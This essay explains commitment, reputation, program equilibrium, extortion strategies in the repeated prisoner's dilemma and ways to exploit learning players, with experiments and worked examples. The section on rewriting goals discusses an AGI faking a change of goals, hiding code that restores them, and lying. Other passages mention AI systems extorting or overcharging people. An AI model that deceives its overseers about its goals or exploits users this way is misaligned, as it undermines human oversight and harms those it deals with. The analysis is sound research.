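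The reply is convincing for small errors, although the equilibrium in which Row gets 2 still exists and the players could settle on it. Large errors do destroy the advantage. If the report is wrong more than a quarter of the time, Row gains more by playing Up than it could lose through Column's reaction, so Up and Left is the only equilibrium. In this game, the leader therefore gains nothing from binding itself, however firmly, if the follower can't reliably detect the commitment.

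### Whether the leader would keep it

Even a formal contract may not bind. Schelling pointed out that the seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the house buyer's bet, and threaten otherwise to sell for $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. The bet then only shifts the bargaining to the seller and the third party. It holds if the third party is hard to reach or has a reputation for never renegotiating.

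Reputation can also replace the contract. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved the main result in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989). A long-lived player faces a series of opponents, who each play once and know what happened in earlier rounds. The opponents think there is a small chance that the long-lived player is a committed type, who always plays the same action. If the long-lived player is patient enough, it gets nearly as much in every equilibrium as it would by openly committing to that action.

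Suppose Row plays the game above against a series of Columns, who initially think there is a 1 percent chance that Row is a committed type that always plays Down. An ordinary Row can imitate that type by always playing Down. A Column plays Left only if she thinks the probability of Down is at most 1/2. If Row then plays Down, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability that Row is the committed type, because that type was certain to play Down and the overall probability of Down was at most 1/2. After six such rounds, the estimate has risen from 1 percent to at least 64 percent, so every later Column expects Down with a probability above 1/2 and plays Right.

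Row therefore gets 1 in at most six rounds before it gets 3 in every round. More generally, if the committed type has initial probability μ, and opponents resist only when they give the committed action a probability of at most π, they can resist at most log μ / log π times. Here that is log 0.01 / log 0.5, or about 6.6. If Row values each round at 99 percent of the one before, its average payoff is at least 1 + 2 × 0.99⁶, or about 2.88, compared with 2 in the single-round equilibrium.

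Row doesn't need to be stubborn, as long as its opponents can't rule out that it is. It accepts six bad rounds to shape what later opponents will believe. In that sense Row manipulates them, although each reasons correctly from what she has seen. A reputation for playing an even mix takes longer to build, because one round shows only one outcome, not the odds behind it. Fudenberg and Levine extended their result to such cases in 1992. Followers who learn by trial and error may also come to respond to a consistent leader, even without a theory about its type.

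The result depends on opponents caring only about their own round. A Column who expected to meet Row again might hold out to teach it that stubbornness doesn't work. Schelling described the same imbalance in wage negotiations. A union that deals with many plants can argue that a concession to one would ruin its position with the rest, while a company with a single plant can't make a similar argument. An AI system that negotiated with millions of people would be in the union's position. Secrecy is one defence, because a player can't stake its reputation on an outcome that nobody else will learn about.

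### When both players can commit

Schelling imagined a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If a buyer and seller there are bargaining over a house, and each knows what it is worth to the other, the first to make a firm offer wins. But suppose they bargain by letter, and each commitment takes effect when its author signs it. The buyer may sign a letter offering $16,000 while the seller's letter demanding $19,000 is already in the post. Both are then committed to incompatible prices, so there is no sale.

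A player who can't receive messages, like the driver who can't read a machine's code, has an advantage here because the other side can't deter it by making a commitment. But the other side has to know this, or it may commit as well.

Schelling also listed defences against threats, several of which don't require great intelligence. Before the other player makes the threat, the threatened player can carry out the act it is meant to deter, or commit herself to doing so. She can make herself impossible to reach, or share the risk with others so that the harm no longer frightens her. She can also make herself unable to comply. A secret ballot protects voters from coercion in this way, because they can't prove how they voted. Most of these defences work only if she adopts them before the other player commits. Being out of town when the threat arrives doesn't help if the other player is already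 bound to carry it out.

Each side thus has a reason to move early. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecasting researcher, described the danger of this in *The Commitment Races Problem* (2019). Agents who choose actions for their consequences want to commit as soon as possible, perhaps before they have thought carefully or learned much about each other. An agent that learns of the other's commitment before making its own may find that its best option is to yield. But a hasty commitment may be disastrous, especially if the other agent has made one too.

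Chicken shows how the power to commit can hurt both players. Suppose each driver can either lock the steering wheel at once, without knowing whether the other has done so, or wait and look. If only one locks, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 2. If both lock, they crash and get 1 each. If both wait, they play the ordinary game, worth 2.5 each in its mixed equilibrium. The choice between locking and waiting is itself a game of Chicken, and in its mixed equilibrium each driver locks with probability 0.6, which makes the two options equally good. The drivers then crash 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent without the option to lock, and each averages 2.2 instead of 2.5.

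A faster player can win such a race against a slower one only if the slower one notices and understands the commitment in time. If she doesn't, the faster player has committed itself to a crash that both want to avoid. It therefore has to make its commitments simple enough for her to follow.

The danger also gives both sides a reason to hold back, as Schelling noted, but they can reduce it by committing in small steps. He suggested that two people who each want to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does too could alternate small contributions, so that neither ever risks much. Conitzer, in *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don’t Resemble Us*, describes a version for computer programs that play a prisoner's dilemma. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The first program adds a line of code that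 commits it to cooperating with probability 0.4. If the second doesn't add a similar line, the first defects the rest of the time, and the second gets at most 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. That is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation, so the second adds its own line, and they continue in turn.

### Programs that read each other

Programs can also commit simultaneously without a race if each can read the other's code. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player in a prisoner's dilemma submits a program, which receives the other program's text as input and then chooses an action. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both get 3 with the payoffs used earlier. A player who submits anything else against it faces defection and gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore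 an equilibrium in a game played only once, which is impossible for players who can't read each other's strategies.

This equilibrium is fragile, since a single extra space in one program would lead both to defect. Conitzer presents a more robust program that Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2018. With a small probability ε it cooperates, and otherwise it simulates what the other program would do against it and does the same. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, but every step has probability ε of ending the chain. Because the chain can end only in cooperation, both cooperate, even if their code isn't identical. A program that always defects gets cooperation from this one only with probability ε, so it averages 1 + 4ε, or 1.2 if ε is 5 percent.

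Letting players read each other's code doesn't guarantee a fair outcome. Tennenholtz proved a counterpart of the folk theorem for programs that play only once, so the lopsided payoffs of 4⅓ and 1 from the repeated prisoner's dilemma are possible here too. One player could submit a program that defects with probability two-thirds against a particular cooperative program and always defects against any other. The other player gains nothing by submitting a different program, and if the first player's program defected slightly less often, the other would do strictly better by submitting the cooperative one. A player who publishes its program before the other responds is again a Stackelberg leader, with a wider range of commitments to choose from.

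Conitzer lists program equilibrium among the routes to cooperation that don't fit humans. A person can't publish her own code and may not be able to understand a machine's. She could delegate the choice to a program, but she would then depend on it to read the other program correctly.

### Rewriting one's own goals

A program might bind itself by changing what it wants. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would often have reason to change its utility function, a numerical description of its goals. They disagree with what they call the strong orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal in any environment. They think some environments would push an intelligent agent to alter its goals, because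 it would see what it could gain from others by doing so.

In a bargaining example from Miller and colleagues, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or both get nothing. One alters its utility function so that receiving less than $80 would be terrible for it. The other agent's best option is then to accept $20. This works like the house buyer's bet, except that there is no third party whom the other side could pay to cancel it. Miller and colleagues apply the same reasoning to promises and blackmail. An agent could make its promises credible by giving itself a strong dislike of breaking them, and it could deter blackmail by making itself abhor giving in.

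Miller and colleagues argue that an agent can sometimes serve its present goals by giving them up. They count the change of goals as part of the agent's behaviour, because others respond to it, so the agent may not do as well by changing only how it acts. They give three conditions: the agent must expect to do better by its old goals if it changes them, it must care how others will treat it, and those others must be able to observe its goals at least in part. The first condition usually holds only if the other two do.

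Their paper also discusses several difficulties with self-modification. An agent would do better still if it could convince others that it had changed without changing. It might also make a genuine change but hide code that later restores its old goals. Others would know this and demand evidence that is hard to fake, and even the altered agent would have to search itself for code that its earlier self had planted. If two agents each insist on 80 percent, neither gets anything, so self-modification is subject to the same races as other commitments.

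An agent that hates giving in to blackmail must still distinguish it from hard bargaining, or from a café that refuses to hand over a coffee until the customer pays. If blackmail is defined too broadly in its new goals, the agent may refuse deals that would have served its old ones.

The power to change goals can also weaken reputation. An agent that has broken a promise can rewrite itself to become trustworthy again, so it loses less by cheating, and others have less reason to rely on its record. Once everyone knows an agent could make itself honest, they will take its failure to do so as a bad sign. But complete honesty has disadvantages too. In another of the paper's examples, an AGI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the AGI can't lie, it says so when the castle is strong, so its silence reveals weakness and the attacker destroys the castle half the time.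 If everyone knows it can lie, the attacker never learns which castle it faces and only raids the fields. The AGI may prefer this small, certain loss to an even chance of losing the castle.

The example leaves out one defence against an agent with an 80 percent floor. Schelling qualified the story of the house by noting that the seller might be enraged enough to refuse out of spite. Someone known to reject insulting offers, even when she loses by it, has already made the same kind of commitment. An agent that understood this would set a lower floor, because she would otherwise refuse and leave it with nothing.

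Miller and colleagues expect AGIs to change their goals most when many comparable AGIs compete for survival. Each might give up almost all its original goals to become a more attractive ally or a more frightening enemy. They expect no such change in an AGI that is by far the most powerful agent, since it doesn't have to worry about how others treat it. The argument therefore applies most strongly while an AGI still depends on people. People could shut it down or refuse to cooperate, which gives it a reason to make credible promises to them. But to know whether its goals had really changed, they would have to inspect a mind more capable than their own.

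## Extorting a larger share in repeated play

The folk theorem allows very lopsided outcomes in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, such as 4⅓ for one player and 1 for the other, but it doesn't show how a player could bring one about. Researchers generally assumed that no simple strategy could force an unequal split. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) found a family of strategies that can, even though the player using them needs to remember only the previous round.

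William Press, a computer scientist, described the discovery in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge. He was searching by computer for something else. His program worked only if a player's strategy affected that player's own score, and it kept crashing at the points where this was false. He took the problem to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who sent him the general solution a day later.

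### How one player can tie two payoffs together

A memory-one strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The outcomes are CC, CD, DC and DD, with the first player's move first, and the first player's corresponding probabilities are p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄. Tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, is (1, 0, 1, 0).

If both players use memory-one strategies, the outcome of each round determines the odds for the next, so play forms a Markov chain. In the long run it usually settles into a stationary distribution v, which gives the share of rounds that end in each outcome. With the payoffs used earlier, the first player's average payoff is 3v₁ + 5v₃ + v₄ and the second player's is 3v₁ + 5v₂ + v₄.

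Both strategies affect v, so one would expect both averages to depend on both strategies. But take any four numbers f, one for each outcome, and average them using the shares in v. Press and Dyson showed that this average is proportional to the determinant of a four-by-four matrix. (A determinant is a single number calculated from a square grid of numbers.) One column of the matrix is f itself, and another depends only on the first player's strategy:

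(p₁ − 1, p₂ − 1, p₃, p₄).

A determinant is zero whenever one column is a multiple of another. If the first player chooses probabilities that make its column a multiple of f, the average of f must therefore be zero, whatever the second player does. Now let f combine the two players' payoffs in each outcome: α times the first player's, plus β times the second player's, plus a constant γ. The players' average payoffs, s₁ and s₂, must then satisfy

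αs₁ + βs₂ + γ = 0.

This is a zero-determinant strategy. Some relations are impossible because the four probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. The first player can use such a strategy to fix the second player's average payoff at any level from 1 to 3, but not to fix its own. The game theorists Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak pointed out on Edge that they already knew of strategies that fix an opponent's payoff, but not of the wider family of zero-determinant strategies.

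A player who can set another's payoff can also vary it. Press and Dyson suggested that the first player could reward some arbitrary feature of the second player's last 1,000 moves to train her to produce it. This manipulates her through experience, because she learns from rewards the other player has arranged.

In *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, Ueda (2026) reached a stronger result without using determinants. The first player's column lists how much that player's probability of cooperating changes from one round to the next after each outcome. Over any number of rounds, these changes add up to the difference between the player's final and initial probabilities of cooperating, which can't exceed 1. Their average therefore shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows, and so does the average of anything proportional to them.

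This argument doesn't depend on the second player's strategy or memory. Earlier proofs for games without discounting assumed that long-run averages exist, but a player can prevent the averages from converging by cooperating and defecting in ever longer blocks. Ueda showed that such a player still can't escape the enforced relation, because the expected total deviation from it stays within a fixed bound however long the game lasts.

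### Extortion by a factor of three

An extortioner insists on a multiple of the other player's surplus, meaning whatever she gets above the payoff of 1 from mutual defection. For a factor of 3, the relation is s₁ − 1 = 3(s₂ − 1). The following table turns it into a strategy. The extortioner's move comes first in each outcome, and the divisor of 26 keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1. (Any divisor of at least 13 would do.)

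| Last round | Extortioner's surplus minus 3 × victim's | Divided by 26 | Probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | 2 − 6 = −4 | −2/13 | 11/13 |
| **CD** | −1 − 12 = −13 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| **DC** | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| **DD** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, where the extortioner has just cooperated, the probability of cooperating again is 1 plus the number in the third column. The resulting strategy resembles tit for tat with occasional unprovoked defections. It defects 2 times in 13 after mutual cooperation, and it never cooperates after mutual defection.

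The victim's long-run payoff depends on how much she cooperates:

| Victim's strategy | Extortioner's average | Victim's average |
|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 1 | 1 |
| **Tit for tat** | 1 | 1 |
| **Flip a coin each round** | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| **Always cooperate** | 3.73 | 1.91 |

Always cooperating is her best reply. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, so she averages 3 × 7/11 = 1.91, while the extortioner averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 3.73. She can't do better, because under the enforced relation any strategy that raised her average would have to raise the extortioner's by three times as much, and the game's payoffs don't allow that.

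By Ueda's bound, the extortioner's expected total surplus is always within 26 points of three times the victim's. That difference could matter in a short game, but over 500 rounds it averages at most about 0.05 points a round.

A higher extortion factor brings the extortioner more if the other player still cooperates fully, but it gives that player less reason to cooperate. As the factor grows, the payoffs approach the folk theorem's 4⅓ for the extortioner and 1 for the other player, who then gains nothing by cooperating. Like any leader, the extortioner must also be committed to its strategy, since it could get 5 a round by always defecting against someone who cooperates whatever happens.

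### Refusing to pay

Press and Dyson distinguish two kinds of victim. One, the evolutionary player, changes her strategy to raise her own score without considering that the extortioner might change its strategy too. In their simulations, an extortioner with a factor of 5 faced a player who repeatedly made small changes that improved her score. In every run she ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94. Press and Dyson didn't prove that this always happens.

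A player with a theory of mind realises that the extortioner has a strategy and might revise it. For her, the game becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Against a factor of 3, she can refuse by always defecting. This reduces her payoff by 0.91 a round compared with full cooperation, but it reduces the extortioner's by 2.73, so she may hope that it will lower its demand.

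That hope is reasonable only if the extortioner is paying attention. If it has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", in Press and Dyson's phrase, she gives up 0.91 a round for nothing. They claim that only a player with a theory of mind can do better, but even such a player can do so only if the extortioner may still change its strategy. Otherwise, the most she can get is 1.91 a round, however well she understands the situation.

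She could also commit to what is sometimes called an unbending strategy, which makes extortion unprofitable. For example, she could always cooperate after the extortioner cooperates and forgive one defection in ten. Against the strategy in the table, she would then average 1.22 and the extortioner 1.65. If the extortioner lowered its factor to 1.5, with the divisor again at twice its minimum, it would average 1.99. If it always cooperated, both would get 3. An extortioner that adjusts to her will therefore become fairer, but one that doesn't will leave her with less than the 1.91 she could have had.

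If both players know about zero-determinant strategies, they may be able to reach an agreement. Press suggested on Edge that each could set the other's score at 3 and lower it for a time after any violation. Neither could gain by cheating, since neither would control its own score.

### Winning matches and losing tournaments

The mathematician Mike Shulman called the paper "simply astounding" but disagreed with some commentators who took the discovery to mean that selfishness beats fairness. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Shulman 2012) explains that tit for tat owes its reputation to tournaments with many players, where the highest total score wins. Tit for tat never outscores its opponent in a single match. It does well because it cooperates profitably with many partners, while an extortioner who meets it ends up in mutual defection.

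Shulman cited a tournament of about 20 strategies that Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran in 2012. A strategy with an extortion factor of 2 won more matches than any other except "always defect", but those two had the lowest total scores. A generous zero-determinant strategy scored much higher. If the average payoffs fall short of 3, a generous player bears the larger part of the shortfall, whereas an extortioner takes the larger part of the surplus. Dyson, replying to Stewart and Plotkin on Edge, said he was still very sceptical of the prisoner's dilemma as a model of how cooperation evolved.

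In an evolving population, a successful strategy becomes more common and so meets itself more often. Two extortioners get only 1 each when they meet. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2013) reports a similar weakness in a strategy that fixes its opponent's payoff at 2. Its opponent there is Pavlov, which repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. The payoff-fixing strategy beats Pavlov by 2.45 to 2, but Pavlov takes over the population because it gets 3 against itself, while the payoff-fixing strategy gets only 2 against itself.

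There is an exception when such players can recognise one another, because they can then cooperate among themselves and control everyone else. Adami and Hintze calculated that a version of the payoff-fixing strategy with this ability would drive out "always defect" if it started with more than 20 percent of the population. They expected the advantage to be short-lived, because rivals would evolve ways to defeat the recognition. Copies of an AI system that could read each other's code might be harder to imitate.

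In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) simulated populations in which individuals copied successful strategies. Populations that began with extortionate strategies moved to generous ones. When the simulations allowed every memory-one strategy (one that depends only on the previous round), all but very small populations spent over 100 times longer near the most stable generous strategies than chance would predict.

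Long memory can also help in a population, although it can't break the relation that a fixed zero-determinant strategy enforces. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) compared 164 strategies and found that sophisticated players with long memories outperformed many that do well in two-player contests. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) compared 195 strategies across thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every setting.

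These results are good evidence that extortion would rarely spread by imitation. They are less relevant when a single capable player deals with people who can't copy it and seldom meet anyone like it.

### How people respond to extortion

The theory predicts that a victim who wants to maximise her own payoff will give in. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested this with 60 biology students at two German universities. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, two extortionate and two generous. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents, matching the 5, 3, 1, 0 table. The experimenters didn't tell the students how long the game would last or that they were playing against a program.

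The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, as the theory requires. But the students cooperated in only 34.2 percent of rounds against them, compared with 67.7 percent against the generous programs. So the generous programs earned over 18 percent more than the extortionate ones. The program with an extortion factor of 3 averaged 19.2 cents a round, about half the 37.3 cents it would have earned if the students had always cooperated.

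In the last ten rounds, a third of the students playing against extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those playing against generous programs. Refusing to cooperate lowered both sides' earnings. Against the stronger extortioner, a student who cooperated 10 percent less often earned 1.1 cents less per round, and the program earned 2.9 cents less.

Hilbe and colleagues attributed the resistance mainly to a concern for fairness. It is less likely that the students lacked time to learn that cooperation paid, because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives to cooperate. Still, some of what looks like punishment may have been habit. The students cooperated 81.1 percent of the time after the program had cooperated and 22 percent of the time otherwise, and this kind of reciprocity reduces cooperation with an extortioner even without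 any intent to punish.

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with 256 students, using the stronger of the two extortionate programs and the stronger of the two generous ones. They varied the length of the game and whether the students knew their opponent was a computer.

| | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
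| **Not told** | Generosity earned more | Generosity earned more |
| **Told** | No significant difference | Extortion earned more |

In the long game, when students knew they were playing a computer, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points and the generous one 2.26. Students cooperated at similar rates with both, 68.4 percent of the time with the extortionate program and 64.5 percent with the generous one. Over the last 60 rounds, the extortionate program averaged 3.13 points, more than it could have earned from constant mutual cooperation.

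Wang and colleagues suggested that people demand less fairness from a machine than from a person. The students may instead have assumed that a computer wouldn't respond to protest, in which case giving in was sensible. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, and Wang and colleagues left open whether a person with a fixed strategy would have been as successful. Under either explanation, a law requiring AI systems to identify themselves could make people easier to extort in long relationships.

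### People as extortioners

People seldom manage to extort one another when they have equal power and can fight back. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) gave one side an advantage. In each group, one student played the prisoner's dilemma separately with two others for 60 rounds. In some groups, that student could also replace a partner every ten rounds with a fourth student, who earned nothing while waiting.

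Hilbe and colleagues counted a central player as an extortioner if they cooperated at least 10 percent less than their partners but still made it worthwhile for the partners to cooperate. Of the 29 central players who could replace partners, 13 were extortioners, compared with 1 of the 17 who couldn't. The extortioners averaged 27.1 cents per interaction and their partners 16.1, while in the other groups with replacement both sides averaged 22.1. Because the players chose whether to extort, some of the extortioners' gain may have come from having more compliant partners. The difference in how many players extorted is more reliable evidence that the power to replace partners encourages extortion.

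A prize for coming out ahead can have a similar effect. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had pairs of students play 49 rounds and offered some of them a €10 bonus for earning at least 10 percent more than their partner. In one version, only one player in each pair could win the bonus, and 10 of the 18 eligible players did. The bonus raised mutual defection from 24 percent of rounds to about 45 percent. Partners resisted by defecting, but the players who behaved like extortioners didn't become more cooperative. Excluding the bonus, they earned less than the generous players in the games without one, so extortion was worthwhile only because the experimenters paid for relative success. An AI system built to outperform its rivals might have the same incentive, even where generosity would earn it more.

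In a different game, people did extort each other without a bonus. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, used a trust game in which only the second player gains by defecting on a cooperator. The first player does best by cooperating if she expects the second to cooperate more than a quarter of the time. A second player can therefore extort by cooperating, for example, half the time. Players met a new partner each round, and the first player saw either the second player's last move or how often he had cooperated so far.

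In this game, extortioners did better when their partners had more information about them. When the first players saw only the last move, no second player earned more than the payoff from mutual cooperation. When they saw the whole record, 34 percent of the second players earned more than that if they chose their moves round by round, and 59 percent did if they submitted a strategy in advance. A single move doesn't reveal how likely a second player is to cooperate, so partners who see nothing else can't hold him to a particular rate of cooperation. A public record lets them do that, but it also lets him build a reputation for cooperating just enough. About a fifth of the first players were willing to cooperate with someone who did so only a quarter of the time, which left them with almost none of the gains.

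### Language models as victims

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested language models against the four programs from the 2014 experiment. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each program. Models trained mainly to follow instructions often kept cooperating after their opponent exploited them. Models trained to reason at length before answering tended to pursue immediate gains, which undermined cooperation. A brief reminder to maximise the total payoff over all rounds made several reasoning models reciprocate more.

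Jung and colleagues considered it a weakness for a model to cooperate equally with generous and extortionate partners, because people don't. But full cooperation maximises a model's payoff against these fixed programs, so cooperating with an extortionate partner isn't necessarily a mistake. It becomes one if the opponent can change its strategy and learns that the model never retaliates. The models they tested, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, were far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, which may behave differently.

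## Steering players who learn from experience

In Press and Dyson's simulations, a victim who kept making small changes that raised her score ended up cooperating fully with her extortioner, without working out what it was doing. Many people and programs learn in a similar way, by repeating what has worked. Advertisers, for example, often leave their bidding to software that learns from past auctions. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) cites evidence that most bidders on the search engine Bing behave as if they learn like this. Such players don't need a theory about their opponent, but an opponent who understands how they learn can plan what they will learn from experience.

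### What a learner can guarantee

Computer scientists measure how well a learner has done by her regret. Suppose a game lasts T rounds. Write aₜ for the action she takes in round t, and uₜ(a) for what action a would have paid her in that round, given what the other player did. Her external regret is the average amount by which the best single action would have beaten her actual choices:

external regret = (1/T) × [max over a of Σ uₜ(a) − Σ uₜ(aₜ)].

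A no-regret learner is one whose external regret shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the other player does. Always picking the action with the highest total payoff so far doesn't guarantee this, because an opponent who foresees each pick can make it the wrong one. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that every learner who doesn't randomise has this problem.

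A standard solution is the exponential weights algorithm. It gives each action a weight and picks actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round, it raises each action's weight by a percentage that depends on how well the action would have done in that round. With k actions, payoffs between 0 and h, and T rounds, a well-chosen percentage keeps expected regret per round below 2h√(ln k / T). For three actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.02.

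This guarantee means the learner's average payoff can't stay below her security value in the long run, because her best fixed action yields at least that value against whatever mixture of moves the other player has used. This holds even if she began without knowing the payoffs. In Matching Pennies, she eventually breaks even against any opponent.

But external regret treats the other player's moves as fixed, when they may depend on the learner's. Two tit-for-tat players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperate throughout and get 3 a round. If the partner's cooperation were fixed, each could have earned 5 a round by always defecting, so each has an external regret of 2 a round. But the partner would have retaliated after the first defection. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show what external regret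 leaves out. If both players minimise it, they learn to defect and get 1 a round each.

### Leading without a commitment

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) show in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that a player who plans ahead, whom they call the optimizer, can get almost its Stackelberg value against a no-regret learner. This value is the most a leader can obtain by committing first.

In Conitzer and Sandholm's game, for example, suppose Row plays Up with 49 percent probability in every round. Each round in which Column plays Left instead of Right adds 0.02 to her total regret. A no-regret learner can play Left in only a vanishing share of rounds, so Row's average approaches 3.49. Row doesn't need a binding contract or a reputation, because Column responds to Row's past play, not its promises. The proof assumes only that the learner has no action that some mixture of her others would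 always match or beat.

Deng and colleagues also identify three cases in which the optimizer can't get more than the Stackelberg value in the long run: the game is zero-sum, the learner has only two actions, or the learner meets a stricter standard called no swap regret. Column has two actions, so Row can't push its average above 3.5.

A learner with three or more actions can do worse if her algorithm is mean-based, meaning it rarely chooses an action whose total payoff so far is well below the best action's. Exponential weights and several other popular algorithms are mean-based.

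### A plan in two phases

Deng and colleagues prove this with the following game, which Hartline also works through. The optimizer chooses the row, and its payoff comes first. (The payoff of 0.1 stands for any small positive number.)

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer would like to play Down while the learner plays Right, which would give it a payoff of 2. An ordinary leader can't get that payoff. If it commits to Down more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the leader gets −2. If it plays Down half the time or a little less, her best response is Right, but the leader averages at most 0. If it plays Up almost always, she plays Left and the leader gets 0. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

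Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and the optimizer plays Up for the first 500 and Down for the rest. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the learner starts with Left, then plays whichever action has the highest total and breaks ties in the optimizer's favor. A learner using exponential weights would behave similarly but switch more gradually.

| Rounds | Optimizer | Learner | Totals for Left, Mid, Right at the end | Optimizer earns |
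|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1–500** | Up | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| **501–550** | Down | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
| **551–1,000** | Down | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

During the first 500 rounds, Left builds up a small lead and Mid falls far behind. Mid becomes the best reply as soon as the optimizer switches to Down, but it needs another 500 rounds to catch up, and by then the game is over. Left loses its lead after only 50 rounds, so the learner moves to Right and stays there until the end. The optimizer earns nothing for the first 550 rounds but still averages 0.9 a round.

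The learner gains 50 in the first phase, loses it over the next 50 rounds and gets 0 from then on. Her total is 0, and no single action played throughout would have earned more, so by the usual measure she has done nothing wrong. Yet in each of the last 450 rounds, Mid would have earned her 1 and the optimizer would have lost 2.

Deng and colleagues describe the general task as a control problem. A mean-based learner's next move depends only on the differences between her totals. If she has three actions, those differences are a point on a plane divided into three regions, one for each action. Each move by the optimizer pushes the point in some direction, and the optimizer looks for the most profitable route through the regions.

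### Overcharging a learning buyer

The same trick works in a market. In an example adapted from Braverman and colleagues, a seller offers one item in each of 1,200 rounds. The item's value to the buyer varies at random, and is $1 in half the rounds, $2 in a quarter and $4 in the other quarter. The buyer decides whether to buy before she sees the price, and she learns from experience separately for each value. With a fixed price, the seller can earn at most $1 a round, or $1,200 in total.

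Instead, the seller gives the item away for 600 rounds and then charges $4. When the item is worth $4, the buyer never loses by taking it. When it is worth $2, she gains $2 in each free round and loses $2 in each later one, so her total from buying stays positive until the end and she never stops. When it is worth $1, she gains $1 in each free round but loses $3 in each later one, so her total falls to zero at about round 800 and she stops buying at that value. The seller earns $800 up to that point, while she always buys, and another $800 from the last 400 rounds, when she buys half the time, for a total of $1,600. She keeps a surplus of $600, compared with $1,200 if the seller had charged $1 throughout.

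The seller can take almost the full $2 a round that the item is worth to the buyer on average if it offers more bidding options and times free and expensive periods to suit each one. It can do this without knowing how likely each value is.

Braverman and colleagues argue that a buyer who keeps paying $4 for something worth $2 looks foolish only to someone who knows the seller's plan. From her own record, she can't tell whether the high prices are permanent or a brief anomaly.

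The buyer has simple defences. If she is mean-based but never bids more than the item is worth to her, the seller's best plan is to start with a high price and lower it, which earns $1,400 in this example. Braverman and colleagues also designed an algorithm that limits the seller to about $1,200. A buyer using it checks, for each value the item might have to her, whether she would have done better by acting as she does when it is worth less. In the example, when the item is worth $2 to her, she would notice that she would already have stopped buying if it were worth $1, and that she would have done better by stopping then.

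### Judging each action by its own record

That algorithm resembles a more general defence. A learner's swap regret is the average amount she could have gained by consistently replacing each of her actions with another. If f is a rule that assigns a replacement f(a) to every action a, then

swap regret = (1/T) × max over f of Σ [uₜ(f(aₜ)) − uₜ(aₜ)].

In the two-phase game, the learner could have kept Left and replaced Right with Mid. That would have earned her 450 more, so her swap regret is 0.45 a round even though her external regret is zero. A no-swap-regret learner judges each action by the rounds in which she used it. When she first tries Right, she starts a fresh record for it and immediately sees that Mid would have been better. The old losses from Mid don't count, so the optimizer's plan fails.

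In any finite game, a learner with almost no swap regret limits the optimizer to about its Stackelberg value. In the rounds where the learner played a given action b, the optimizer played some mixture of its own actions. Because the learner has almost no swap regret, b is almost a best response to that mixture. The optimizer could therefore have got about the same average payoff by committing to the mixture in advance, and no commitment brings it more than the Stackelberg value. This holds for every b, and so for the whole game. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves a converse, that if an algorithm allows high swap regret, an optimizer can beat its Stackelberg value in some game by at least half that regret.

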